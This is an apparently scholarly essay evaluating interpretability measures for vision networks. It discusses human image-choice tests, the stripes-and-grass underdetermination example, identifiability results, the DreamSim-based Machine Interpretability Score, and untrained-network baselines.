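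However, people don't click at random, and someone who had seen no explanation would probably click on the main object in the photograph. That could work well, because Colin and colleagues chose features that were important to the model's classification of an image, and such features probably often lie on the object. The instructions warned participants that the feature was not necessarily about the main object, but the paper does not report how well people click without any explanation. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much of a score of 71 or 86 comes from what people learned about the feature.

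The missing baseline could also differ between models. ViT-B learned to name the object in each photograph, so its features may lie on that object more often than those of DINOv2, which never saw a label. If they do, people who knew nothing about either model would score higher on ViT-B. Colin and colleagues found the same kind of problem in the two-option test, and they could check for it here in the same way, by running the task with uninformative explanations.

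ViT-B's lead over the best of the newer models also depends heavily on the method used to make the heatmaps. Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from a second method, HSIC. ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. ViT-S fell from second place to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP, and SigLIP replaced DINOv2 in last place, seven points below it. Colin and colleagues say that the broad order survives, and DINOv2 and SigLIP do remain the two lowest.

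The judge of plausibility is a CLIP model, and CLIP is also one of the six models under test. Colin and colleagues tried six other judges, and among the five models of similar size, ViT-B always came first and SigLIP last. The order of the other three was less stable. CLIP scored highest of the newer models with the original judge, but well below both DINO models when BLIP was the judge.

The six models' plausibility scores also differ very little. In one of the paper's examples, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" score the same when the judge sees whole images. When it sees crops, the specific description scores 0.29 and the general one 0.26. That gap is larger than the range of the six models' scores, so a model's position in the table could depend on whether people tended to name an object or one of its parts.

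Other automated measures give further reason for caution. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compares several standard measures of how interpretable a vision autoencoder's directions are. It also introduces a new measure, in which a language model describes a direction and then uses the description to predict where the direction will be active. The standard measures did not correlate with one another or with the new one. The clicking and description scores tended to agree across the six models, which counts in their favour, although six models are very few.

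Colin and colleagues tested only the final representation of each model, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues had sampled units from many layers. Colin and colleagues also switched from single units to autoencoder directions and gave participants heatmaps. Because of these changes, comparing their scores with the older ones cannot show the effect of removing elimination alone.

The new tasks require more than the old one. A participant who knows only that a feature is not about corn would not know where to click or what to write. But Colin and colleagues acknowledge that an outside model cannot directly establish whether a description captures the feature. Suppose a feature responds to feathers and all nine photographs show birds. Feathers cover most of a bird, so the heatmaps would not help much, and every participant might write "bird". They would agree perfectly, the description would fit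 every photograph, and a click on the bird in a new photograph would probably score well.

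## The view that interpretability requires the underlying factor and its causes

A careful person can label a feather unit "bird" because the photographs fit "bird", "feathers" and "beak" about equally well, and nothing else in the task favours one over the others. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, which means that incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence, so we cannot tell from the evidence which is right.

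Some researchers conclude that understanding a feature means knowing which underlying factor it tracks and what its activation causes in the network. On this view, correct choices in the image-choice test do not prove understanding. They rule out many ideas about the feature but leave more than one possible, and a person who has settled on the wrong one does not understand the feature.

The set is large because the test is easy to pass. A participant's idea of the feature gives the right answer whenever it ranks the strong query image above the weak one. The online version had twenty trials per unit, so an idea that orders those twenty pairs correctly gets a perfect score, however it ranks other images. The two photographs in a pair also usually differ in many ways. For the heron and the lorry, even "animal" or "no wheels" gives the right answer.

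### Stripes and grass

An invented example shows that someone can have the wrong idea of what a unit detects and still choose mostly the right images. Suppose that, in a collection of 10,000 photographs, a unit that detects stripes is strongly active on every photograph with stripes and inactive on the rest. Most of the striped things are zebras, so stripes and grass usually appear together.

| | Grass | No grass |
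|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 475 | 25 |
| No stripes | 25 | 9,475 |

In each trial, the experimenter draws the strong query image at random from the 500 striped photographs and the weak one from the other 9,500. One participant believes that the unit detects grass. This person picks the photograph with grass and guesses if both show it or neither does. They are right if only the strong image shows grass, wrong if only the weak one does, and right half the time otherwise, so their expected score is

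½ + ½ × (475/500 − 25/9,500) ≈ 0.974

The participant wrongly believes that the unit detects grass but still answers correctly in about 97.4% of trials. Someone who knows that the unit detects stripes would score 100%, but 30 answers, the usual number per unit in the online experiments, are too few to distinguish the two beliefs reliably. If everyone who answered held the wrong belief, there would still be a 45% chance that all 30 answers were correct.

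The two beliefs lead to opposite choices when a trial pairs a photograph that has stripes but no grass with one that has grass but no stripes, and the person who thinks the feature responds to grass is always wrong. Random drawing produces such a pair about once in 7,600 trials, but an experimenter looking for the difference could include one on purpose.

Recruiting more people does not always help. If the experimenter draws twenty pairs and shows everyone the same ones, there is about a one-in-three chance that every strong image shows grass and no weak image does. In that case, the two beliefs lead to the same answer on every trial.

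An attentive participant could sometimes conclude from the reference images that grass isn't necessary, because about 37% of random sets of nine striped photographs include at least one without grass. In the other 63%, all nine photographs show both stripes and grass.

Real networks do respond to things that merely accompany an object. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which image models recognised fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them. Someone who saw such photographs would probably say "fish". Sharkey and colleagues warn that strongly activating examples invite people to project familiar concepts onto a network, and show only what correlates with a component's activation, not what causes it. They also describe an experiment with the language model BERT in which people gave the same direction very different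 meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

### Having a property and showing it

Philosophers distinguish between having a property and being an example of it. A colour card in a paint shop has a size, a weight and a shape, but it is a sample only of the colour, because customers know to ignore the rest. The philosopher Catherine Elgin holds that an example shows a property only if it makes that property stand out from the others it has.

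A photograph of a zebra on grass shows stripes, grass, four legs and daylight, but does not by itself single out any of them. A striped awning among the strong references would draw attention to the stripes, as would an empty meadow among the weak ones. In the invented collection, however, only about 2% of random sets of nine weak photographs would include any grass.

*From superposition to sparse codes* gives a similar example with words. A person asked to pick the odd one out of "apple", "orange" and "android" will choose "android" if they are thinking of fruit and "orange" if they are thinking of phone software. The paper suggests that people in the image-choice test work out the relevant context from all the references together. This works if the references support one context much better than any other, but nine images of zebras on grass don't, and adding a tenth of the same kind wouldn't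 help.

### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Even someone who correctly settles on stripes has learned only half of what this view requires, because they still do not know what the unit does. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often make causal claims on evidence that isn't causal. Their subject is language models, but their framework applies to any network. It comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted questions into three levels. For the stripes unit, they would be:

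| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| Association | Is the unit usually active when an image shows stripes? |
| Intervention | If a researcher switches the unit off, how do the network's answers change on average? |
| Counterfactual | The network called this photograph "zebra". Would it have done so if the unit had been off? |

Evidence from one level does not justify a claim at a higher one.

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state their estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. The image-choice test estimates the probability that a person who has studied the references will pick the stronger of two extreme images. Questions about what the unit encodes or does concern a different quantity, so a more precise interpretability score does not help answer them.

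Joshi and colleagues use "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart. If every trial pairs a zebra on grass with an office, "stripes" and "grass" belong to the same class. One trial that pairs a striped awning with an empty meadow separates them. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

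The image-choice test compares only extreme images, which enlarges the class of explanations that answer it perfectly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which treats explanations as statistical models of a network, makes the general point that removing questions from a test can only add to this class. Extreme images suited Borowski and colleagues' original purpose, but they make the test a poor way to find out which idea about a unit is correct.

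Joshi and colleagues apply their framework to a score similar to the image-choice score. Researchers studying language models often have an automated system describe a feature in words, then measure how well the description predicts where the feature is active in new text. They may then report that the feature corresponds to the concept described. Joshi and colleagues classify such a score as evidence of association only. The description separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't, but this doesn't confirm that the feature has a causal role.

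An image-choice score is, if anything, weaker evidence about meaning, because it comes without a description that somebody could try to refute.

Two of the paper's six authors, David Klindt and Wieland Brendel, helped to develop the automated image-choice scores, which suggests that the criticism comes from people who know what these scores are good for. A researcher can build a good measure of prediction and still deny that prediction is enough to establish what a feature means.

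The paper also reports a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable results. Verbs such as "encodes" are a common cause.

They hold that determining exactly what a feature means takes counterfactual evidence, and that predictive descriptions and interventions are not enough. They admit that this evidence is exceptionally difficult to obtain. Some counterfactuals about a network are easy to check, since a researcher can run the same photograph again with one unit switched off. It is much harder to say what the network would have done if a zebra in the photograph had had no stripes, because someone has to decide what a stripeless zebra looks like and what else in the picture stays the same.

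The result of an intervention can also be consistent with several explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term overdetermination for cases where a network has several pathways, each of which is enough to produce the same behaviour. If a researcher switches off the stripes unit and the network still outputs "zebra", the unit may have no role, or another pathway may have taken over. Occlusion experiments, which cover part of an image, and ablation experiments, which switch off part of a network, therefore need careful interpretation too.

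### Why images alone do not reveal the factors

A larger collection of photographs will include some with stripes but no grass, which helps if someone already has "stripes" and "grass" in mind as separate candidates. Finding the factors in the first place is harder, and mathematicians have shown that images alone are not enough to do it.

The relevant concept is identifiability. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define it for a statistical model with parameters θ that gives each possible observation a probability. The model is identifiable if

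P(*x*; θ₁) = P(*x*; θ₂) for every *x* implies θ₁ = θ₂

In other words, two different settings of the parameters never produce exactly the same data. Their example of a model that fails this condition is a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. It is 69% for a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and also for a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, so you can't tell which pair the computer is using, however many tosses you see.

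Suppose that a few independent factors generate the data through an unknown, possibly very complicated process, and that a researcher sees only the data. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain why the researcher can't identify the factors just by searching for quantities that vary independently. They use a construction that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s and that Hyvärinen and Pajunen extended in 1999.

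For example, children's heights and weights are correlated, so they cannot both be independent factors. But a doctor can replace each child's weight with a percentile among children of the same height. This percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two numbers together still determine the child's weight. This gives two independent factors, height and weight-for-height. Starting with weight instead gives a different pair, weight and height-for-weight. Both pairs fit the data perfectly. According to *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018), independence alone leads to the absurd result that any observed variable could count as one of the factors.

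Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version aimed at neural networks. A representation is "disentangled" if each part of it changes with only one factor. They showed that for any set of two or more independent, continuous factors *z*, there are infinitely many invertible functions *f* for which *f*(*z*) has exactly the same distribution as *z*, although every part of *f*(*z*) depends on every part of *z*.

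The simplest case has two independent factors, say shape *s* and colour *c*, that follow the same bell curve centred on zero. The mixtures (*s* + *c*)/√2 and (*s* − *c*)/√2 are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A world built from shape and colour can therefore produce the same photographs as a world built from the two mixtures. A method that uses only photographs cannot distinguish the two worlds, so any representation it learns will be entangled in at least one of them.

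Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets with known factors. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. They also found no way to identify good models without the true factors.

They leave open the possibility that the task can be done in practice. Real images may have structure that rules out most of the alternatives, but researchers have to say what structure they are assuming. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe assumptions that are sufficient. One is that the data form a time series in which each factor depends on its own past. Another is that the researcher also observes something that changes how the factors are distributed, such as which person or country each data point came from. Either assumption requires the factors to be independent under many more conditions, which eliminates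 most of the false solutions.

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, which learn their directions without labels. The sparsity penalty adds an assumption, which is reasonable because most photographs contain very few of the things a photograph could contain. But Joshi and colleagues point out that several different sets of sparse directions can fit the activations about equally well. A high interpretability score doesn't show that a direction is the only one that could have scored highly.

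### What training on labels can recover

Most of the networks in the image-choice experiments learned from labelled photographs, and labels are extra information that can help a network recover the underlying factors. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, a network that learns almost any classification task recovers the factors up to a linear transformation. Cross-entropy, the standard training objective for classifiers, penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability.

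*From superposition to sparse codes* uses this theorem as the first of three steps from a network's activations to interpretable features. Under the theorem, *y* = *Az*, where *z* is the list of true factors, *y* is the network's representation, and *A* is a fixed table of numbers. Each number in the representation is therefore a weighted sum of the true factors, even though the process that produced the images and the one inside the network are both very complicated.

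The theorem does not show that any single unit matches a factor, since a unit equal to 0.8 × shape + 0.6 × colour is consistent with it. It also concerns the representation just before the final classification, whereas the 2023 image-choice experiments sampled units from many layers.

The assumptions are also strong. Images of each class must cluster around a centre, training must reach the best possible solution, and the representation must have exactly as many dimensions as there are factors. The paper acknowledges that the last assumption conflicts with superposition.

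The second step is meant to undo the mixing. If only a few factors are present in any one image, a mathematical theory called compressed sensing shows that a method can recover them even when they outnumber the dimensions. With *N* factors, at most *K* of them present at a time, the number of dimensions *M* has to exceed roughly

*K* log(*N*/*K*)

Colin and colleagues used autoencoders with 7,680 directions, of which at most 38 were active. For these sizes the formula gives about 200, which is below the 768 dimensions of their models. The formula omits a constant factor, so this is only a rough indication that recovery is possible, and a sparse autoencoder may not achieve it. The paper cites a proof that the simple encoders in these autoencoders fall short of the best possible recovery, which might explain why researchers don't always find the same directions from one model to the next.

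The third step uses interpretability scores because nobody knows the true factors behind real photographs, which makes it impossible to check directly whether a method has found them. The paper proposes using interpretability as a substitute for that check. It gives the true factors the maximum score of 1 by definition and assumes that any mixture of two factors scores lower.

The assumption is plausible for elephants and balls, which seldom appear together, but it fails for stripes and grass, which usually do. Suppose a second unit adds stripes and grass, so that it is most active on the 475 photographs with both and least active on the 9,475 with neither. If the queries come from those extremes, a person who thinks the unit detects stripes and a person who thinks it detects grass will both score 100%. The mixed unit is at least as easy as the pure stripes unit, on which the person who thought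 it detected grass scored 97.4%. So when two factors usually occur together, a high score cannot show that a method has separated them. Researchers can use images with known factors to measure whether high scores go with recovered factors in practice.

### Rival hypotheses, nameless factors and practical purposes

A defender of the image-choice test could reply that no science can exclude every rival theory with a finite set of observations, yet scientists still learn a great deal, often by preferring the simplest theory that fits. However, "stripes" is no simpler an explanation than "grass". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts simplicity as a legitimate reason for preferring an explanation, but cites research in which many incompatible explanations of a small network remained even after the researchers kept only the accurate and minimal ones.

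The comparison with other sciences also makes the image-choice test look worse. Astronomers cannot rearrange the stars, but researchers studying a network can show it any image and change any activation. Because they can rule out rival explanations so easily, they have less excuse for not doing so.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that does this for language models. It keeps several hypotheses about a feature, designs examples for which they predict different results, and revises them when they fail. If several distinct hypotheses have similar support, the system reports all of them and labels the feature polysemantic. The label may sometimes be wrong, since the system could apply it to a unit that responds only to stripes if it never found an example that separated stripes from grass. Still, reporting both hypotheses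 is more informative than reporting a single number.

A second reply is that there may be no factor that people could name. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, in which totals wrap around like hours on a clock. The network used Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, instead of carrying digits as people would, and researchers recognised the method only in retrospect. If image networks also use unfamiliar concepts, it seems wrong to require a feature to correspond to something like shape or colour.

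Joshi and colleagues largely accept this. They do not think that identifiability requires a uniquely true list of factors, and they expect that people will sometimes need new words for what they find. They care about which differences between features show up under the available tests. If two descriptions make the same predictions under every possible intervention, there is nothing more to learn about which is right. This position is easier to defend than the demand for "the" underlying factor, but it does not vindicate the stripes-and-grass participant, whose belief fails a test that anyone could run.

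The last reply is that prediction is enough for many purposes. Someone who wants to sort more photographs from the same collection loses very little by believing that the feature detects grass. Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic programme, set out by Neel Nanda and others in 2025, in which researchers choose practical tasks that stand in for their ultimate goals and judge methods by their performance on those tasks. In one success, chess grandmasters improved by studying concepts that researchers had extracted from a chess program, and this did not require first proving that the concepts were uniquely correct.

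Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a practical task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail on the real goal. They cite classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features, which did worse when the data changed. Similarly, someone who thinks a zebra feature responds to grass would misjudge an image of a zebra in a car park.

The pragmatic programme is a weak defence of interpretability scores. According to Joshi and colleagues, its supporters also distrust automated interpretability scores and want to judge methods by results on well-chosen tasks. By that standard, choosing between two extreme photographs would have to resemble something people need to do. It does if the purpose is to compare ways of illustrating a unit, as it was for Borowski and colleagues. But an engineer who wants to know whether a network will still recognise zebras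 after someone removes the unit has to predict something the participants never had to consider.

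## Whether the test measures more than resemblance between images

Participants in the image-choice test compare photographs and never examine the network itself. Programs that only measure how alike the photographs look do well on nearly the same units as people. If comparing photographs is enough to do well, a high score may show only that the images that activate a unit most strongly look alike.

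### The Machine Interpretability Score

Zimmermann and colleagues built the best-known of these programs in 2024 and called its output the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS). The program uses DreamSim, a model that turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two photographs by the angle between their lists. Nearly identical photographs have a similarity close to 1. DreamSim combines several vision networks, and its developers trained it further on people's judgements of which images look alike.

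In each trial, the program works out how similar each query image is, on average, to the nine strong references and to the nine weak ones. Write *s*(*q*, *E*) for the average similarity between a query *q* and a set of references *E*, with a plus sign for the strong images and a minus sign for the weak ones. The program then computes how much better each query fits the strong set than the weak set:

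Δ₊ = *s*(*q*₊, *E*₊) − *s*(*q*₊, *E*₋)

Δ₋ = *s*(*q*₋, *E*₊) − *s*(*q*₋, *E*₋)

If Δ₊ is larger than Δ₋, the program has matched the images correctly. The size of the gap determines how confident it is:

*p* = σ((Δ₊ − Δ₋)/0.16), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive gap gives a value near 1. The unit's MIS is the average of *p* over 20 trials.

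The program cannot have produced its scores with the published formula, which multiplies the gap by 0.16 instead of dividing the gap by 0.16. With similarities between 0 and 1, the gap is at most 2, so multiplying would never give a score above 0.58, but Zimmermann and colleagues report groups of units that average 0.99. Dividing by 0.16 gives scores in the range they report.

Take the trial with the heron and the lorry, and suppose the similarities are as follows.

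| | To the strong references (birds) | To the weak references (cars, bowls, keyboards) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lorry | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.10 |

The gap is 0.25 − (−0.10) = 0.35. Dividing by 0.16 gives about 2.19, and the sigmoid turns that into 0.90.

The MIS is the program's average confidence, not its share of correct answers. If the gap were 0.14 on all twenty trials, the program would choose correctly every time, but the unit would still score only 0.71. The figure of 0.16 comes from fitting the MIS to the range of the human scores, using 5% of the units that people had been tested on. Because of this fitting, the evidence is in which units score higher than others, not in the program's scores being about as high as people's.

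### Elimination is built into the formula

The same gap can be written as a sum of two parts:

[*s*(*q*₊, *E*₊) − *s*(*q*₋, *E*₊)] + [*s*(*q*₋, *E*₋) − *s*(*q*₊, *E*₋)]

The first bracket measures how much better the strong query fits the strong references. The second measures how much better the weak query fits the weak references, which a participant uses to choose by elimination. The formula gives both brackets equal weight.

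Suppose that, in the trial where the weak references and one query image show corn, both query images have a similarity of 0.30 to the strong references. The first bracket is then zero. The corn photograph has a similarity of 0.45 to the weak references, and the other photograph has 0.25. The difference is 0.20, which gives the trial a score of 0.78, although the strong references contributed nothing.

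Zimmermann and colleagues describe both strategies as ways for participants to solve the task, so a program that imitates participants ought to use both. But because the MIS uses both, it cannot correct the flaw revealed when people scored above chance without informative strong images. It could help measure that flaw, because a researcher can compute the first bracket alone for any number of units with very little computation. The first bracket alone gives 0.83 instead of 0.90 in the heron trial, and 0.50 in the corn trial.

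### How well the program predicts people

Zimmermann and colleagues compared the MIS with the human scores from the 2023 experiments and found a correlation of 0.80 across individual units. Because each human score came from only about 30 answers, a simulation suggested that even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only about 0.82. Squaring these correlations shows that resemblance between photographs accounts for 64% of the variance in human scores, out of a possible 67%, or roughly 95% of the variance that any predictor could explain.

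In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tried to explain these differences using two properties of the units' activations, but neither helped. The program succeeded by using the activations only to sort the photographs.

How the program measures resemblance also matters. With two older similarity models, LPIPS and DISTS, the correlation across units was only 0.50 and 0.70, respectively. DreamSim is clearly better than either at predicting which images people consider similar, so a program predicts people's interpretability scores better when its judgements of likeness are closer to theirs.

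The correlation between averages for whole networks was much higher, at 0.98, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. LPIPS and DISTS did just as well on these averages, though they did much worse on single units. Two of the nine networks also appear several times, because people were tested on them in more than one setting. The human scores for the nine networks on the standard test were close together, so the extra settings probably account for much of the correlation.

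The most convincing check was a new experiment. The team computed the MIS for every unit of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that people had not yet been tested on, and selected the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest in each network. The highest averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the lowest averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. The team then ran the usual test on these units with 236 new participants. People did best on the units with the highest MIS, worst on those with the lowest, and in between on randomly drawn units. Their scores were close to the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.85, although a sample made up of extremes tends to produce a high correlation.

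Leavitt and Morcos had recommended making predictions that could fail, and this was one. Zimmermann and colleagues also call the experiment a causal intervention, which is harder to accept, because they chose which units to show people but did not change how alike a unit's images looked while keeping everything else the same. The experiment shows that the MIS can pick out units that people will find easy or hard, but not why people find them so.

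### A survey of 835 networks

An automated score allows much larger comparisons. Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which took about 1,000 hours on graphics processors. They estimate that the same survey with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars.

The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every network, so most of the difference between networks came from their worst units. In the networks with the most varied units, the scores formed two clusters, one of them only slightly above 0.5.

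Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.5 to −0.6. The human experiments had found no such relationship, but they covered only nine networks and could easily have missed a correlation of this size. Many of the 835 networks are variants of the same designs, so they are not fully independent evidence.

A similar pattern appeared within a single network during training. The average MIS of a ResNet-50 was already above 0.5 before training, rose to about 0.93 during the first pass through the training images, and then fell as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to understand.

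Both results have another possible explanation. To classify well, a network has to respond in the same way to a dog asleep on a sofa and a dog running through snow. As it gets better at this, the photographs that most strongly activate a unit may look less alike, which would lower the MIS whether or not the unit had become harder to understand. The survey alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

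The team also scored the directions found by sparse autoencoders. On one layer of GoogLeNet, the original units scored 0.91 and the autoencoders' directions scored between about 0.90 and 0.92. On a layer of ResNet-50, the original units scored 0.85 and the directions reached 0.92. If the MIS measures resemblance, the ResNet-50 result means that an autoencoder can find directions whose most strongly activating images look more alike than those of the original units.

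A network can score highly even if it classifies images badly. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (von Rad and Seuffert, 2024) removed varying shares of GoogLeNet's weights. Without retraining, some of the pruned networks classified only about 0.1% of photographs correctly, no better than guessing among 1,000 categories, but their machine interpretability score (MIS) remained high. Von Rad and Seuffert point out that people could still predict which images would activate the units of a network that mainly told colours apart, even though it would be nearly useless as a classifier.

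Scores were also consistently low in the final layer, where each unit stands for one category, such as goldfish. This is surprising because the purpose of these units is the best known, and their strongest images should mostly show the same kind of thing. A unit's score was also unrelated to how accurately the network recognised its category. The surveys and the human experiments left out the final layer, so people might do well on these units, and the low scores may be due to a flaw in the program.

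### Scoring resemblance without a choice

A year before the MIS, Klindt and colleagues proposed a simpler measure, the Interpretability Index. It is the average similarity between all pairs of the five images that most strongly activate a direction. It uses no query images or weak references, and it doesn't involve a choice between images.

Suppose a unit's five strongest images all show cats, and any two of them have a similarity of 0.6. The index, which averages similarity over all pairs, is then 0.6. If the unit also responds to cars, the top five might be three cars and two cats. Four of the ten pairs would then match two cars or two cats, with a similarity of 0.6, and the other six would match a car with a cat, with a similarity of, say, 0.2. The average falls to 0.36, so the polysemantic unit gets a lower score.

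People may have no trouble with this unit in the image-choice test. If a query image shows a cat and some of the strong references are cats, they can pick it and ignore the cars. Klindt and colleagues' simulated participant similarly compares each query only with the strong reference it most resembles. The MIS instead averages over all nine references, so the cars would lower its confidence. Testing both programs on a set of polysemantic units could therefore show which one chooses more like people do.

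Klindt and colleagues used the simulated test to check that the index made sense, but they preferred the index because it took less computation and because the simulated participant often scored close to 100%, which made it hard to compare directions. They treated the choice between two images as an indirect measure of how alike a direction's strongest images are.

The researchers also tried three measures of similarity between images: average colour, LPIPS, and whether the images had the same category label. In a network trained on small photographs, directions found by grouping similar activations scored higher than single units on all three. The advantage was largest for colour and smallest for category, so how much more interpretable the directions seem depends on the measure of similarity.

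Later measures are also based on resemblance. The score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) is meant to show whether a neuron responds to only one thing. In a test of 1,000 questions, people compared the images that most strongly activated each of two neurons and picked the more uniform set. Their choices matched the score 79% of the time. The paper concludes that the score aligns well with "human perception of similarity". That fairly describes what the participants judged, since they could compare the two sets without predicting anything about either neuron.

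### Two ways to read the agreement

A program can predict human scores by comparing photographs, so the image-choice test may measure only how alike a unit's exemplars look. But people may come to understand a feature by seeing that likeness, in which case measuring the likeness is a good way to measure how well people understand the feature.

The formula for the MIS supports the more sceptical interpretation, because it requires only an ordered list of items and a way to compare them, not a network. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) applies the score to vision networks, to language models given single words, and to 168 neurons recorded while two subjects looked at photographs. The score would work equally well on holiday photographs sorted by altitude, with snowy peaks at the top of the list and beaches at the bottom. People would score close to 100% even if they thought the photographs were sorted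 by the amount of snow.

A defender of the test could reply that people learn most concepts by noticing what examples have in common. A child who has seen several dogs can recognise another without being able to define "dog", and it would be odd to say that the child has learned only how dogs resemble each other. DreamSim learned from people's judgements of similarity, which would explain why it can predict where they will notice a common feature.

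Predicting how difficult a task is also differs from explaining how people do it. The number of digits in a multiplication problem is a good guide to how many schoolchildren will get it wrong, but the children don't solve it by counting digits. Similarly, resemblance might make a unit easy because it helps people find the feature. But comparing the photographs, unlike counting digits, does give the answer. The program proves that it is possible to pass the test without forming any idea of the feature.

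A correlation between units' scores can't show whether people pass the test by judging resemblance between images, because a person and a program could both get 24 out of 30 trials right on a unit and make different mistakes. When Klindt and colleagues compared individual choices instead, their program matched people's with a score of at most 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the program used LPIPS, the weakest of the three similarity models, so a better program might match people more closely.

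Some features should separate the two interpretations. For example, a unit might respond to spirals, and its strongest images might be a snail shell, a staircase seen from above and a hurricane photographed from space. People who notice the spirals can easily pick out a new one, but a program that compares the overall look of the photographs might find little in common between them. If such units were common, people would do well on many units with a low MIS, and the correlation would be well below its ceiling. It isn't, so either such units are rare among those tested or DreamSim is sensitive to the spiral. Either way, the existing scores give little evidence that people do anything a measure of likeness would miss.

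Researchers could test whether participants have identified the feature by building trials in which relying on the feature and relying on overall resemblance would lead to different choices. The standard test includes such trials only by chance. For example, after seeing a snail, a spiral staircase and a hurricane, a participant might choose between a coiled rope and a straight staircase. Picking the rope would show that they had found the spiral.

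Broad similarity between images may matter more for understanding than similarity in visual detail. Colin and colleagues measured how closely image similarity in each of their six vision transformers matched people's judgments. Closer matches on broad distinctions, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, went with better scores on the clicking and description tasks, with correlations of about 0.85 on one dataset. Closer matches on fine distinctions, such as how alike two species of butterfly look, were not associated with better scores. One of the fine-grained datasets was NIGHTS, which was used to train DreamSim.

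This result is tentative because it comes from only six models and many comparisons. It also concerns how whole models represent images, not how alike one feature's exemplars look. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a similarity model that predicts the image-choice test so well would also predict whether people can locate or describe a feature.

### What agreement with people validates

The MIS is a good substitute for the human image-choice test, at least for units like those that people have been tested on. A researcher can reasonably use it instead of paying for 30 answers per unit. The evidence is weaker for the hundreds of networks in the survey that no participant has been tested on, especially when their averages differ by only a few hundredths.

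A program that reproduces the scores from the human test gives a good estimate of whatever that test measures, whether that is understanding or only resemblance between images. The correlation would be 0.80 in either case, so the program's agreement with people does not validate the human test.

If interpretability is defined by people's performance, as Klindt and colleagues define it, the test needs no further validation. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports a result that is hard to reconcile with that position. It introduces automated measures of how clear, similar and polysemantic a network's concepts appear to people, and in its user studies these measures often outperformed the participants. A program can outperform people only when the right answers come from something other than people's judgement. In the image-choice test,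 they come from the unit's activations, which determine which image is correct but not whether anyone has understood the unit.

The difference would matter most if developers trained networks to score well. Zimmermann and colleagues observe that researchers can optimise whatever they can measure at scale, and they hope someone will find a version of the MIS suitable for training. They also warn that this could produce models that "ace our metric" while their workings remain obscure. Such training would reward units whose strongest photographs look alike and whose weakest photographs are easy to rule out. In ordinary networks, people also do well on these units in the test, but nobody has shown that these are the units people understand.

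## Whether untrained networks and uninformative explanations also score well

Scoring a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, is one way to check whether a unit's high interpretability score reflects a clear concept learned in training. If the random network's units score just as highly, the score is not evidence that training had any effect.

The random network is a null model, a comparison case without the property that researchers want the score to detect. Many of the saliency maps that Leavitt and Morcos criticised failed this kind of test because they looked nearly the same after experimenters reset the network's parameters.

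A high score is weaker evidence when units in untrained networks often reach it too. Suppose 90% of units in trained networks score above 0.8, but only 30% of units in untrained networks do. A score above 0.8 then triples the odds that a unit comes from a trained network. If 85% of units in untrained networks also score above 0.8, the odds rise by only 6%.

Each null model tests a different claim:

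| What the researcher replaces | Claim under test |
|---|---|
| Trained weights, with random ones | Training produced what the score detects |
| An autoencoder's learned directions, with random ones | The autoencoder found better directions than chance would |
| The explanation, with one for another feature | The explanation says something about this feature |

### Vision networks before training

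Zimmermann and colleagues tracked a ResNet-50 through training and found that its average MIS was above chance from the start. Many of the untrained units seemed to depend heavily on colour, judging by the images that activated them most strongly.

Untrained networks can be expected to score well because their units can respond to colour. A filter with random weights multiplies the red, green and blue values by different amounts as it slides across the image. Without further processing, its average output over all positions depends almost entirely on the image's average colour. Real units add further steps, but one of them could easily rank orange photographs highest and blue ones lowest. A person or a program could then match the query images by colour.

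Nearly all of the rise to 0.93 during the first pass through the training images came from the later layers. In the early layers, units with random weights scored about as well as they did after one pass, so a good score there is weak evidence of learning. These results come from one network and from the automated score, so they do not show how well people would do on untrained units.

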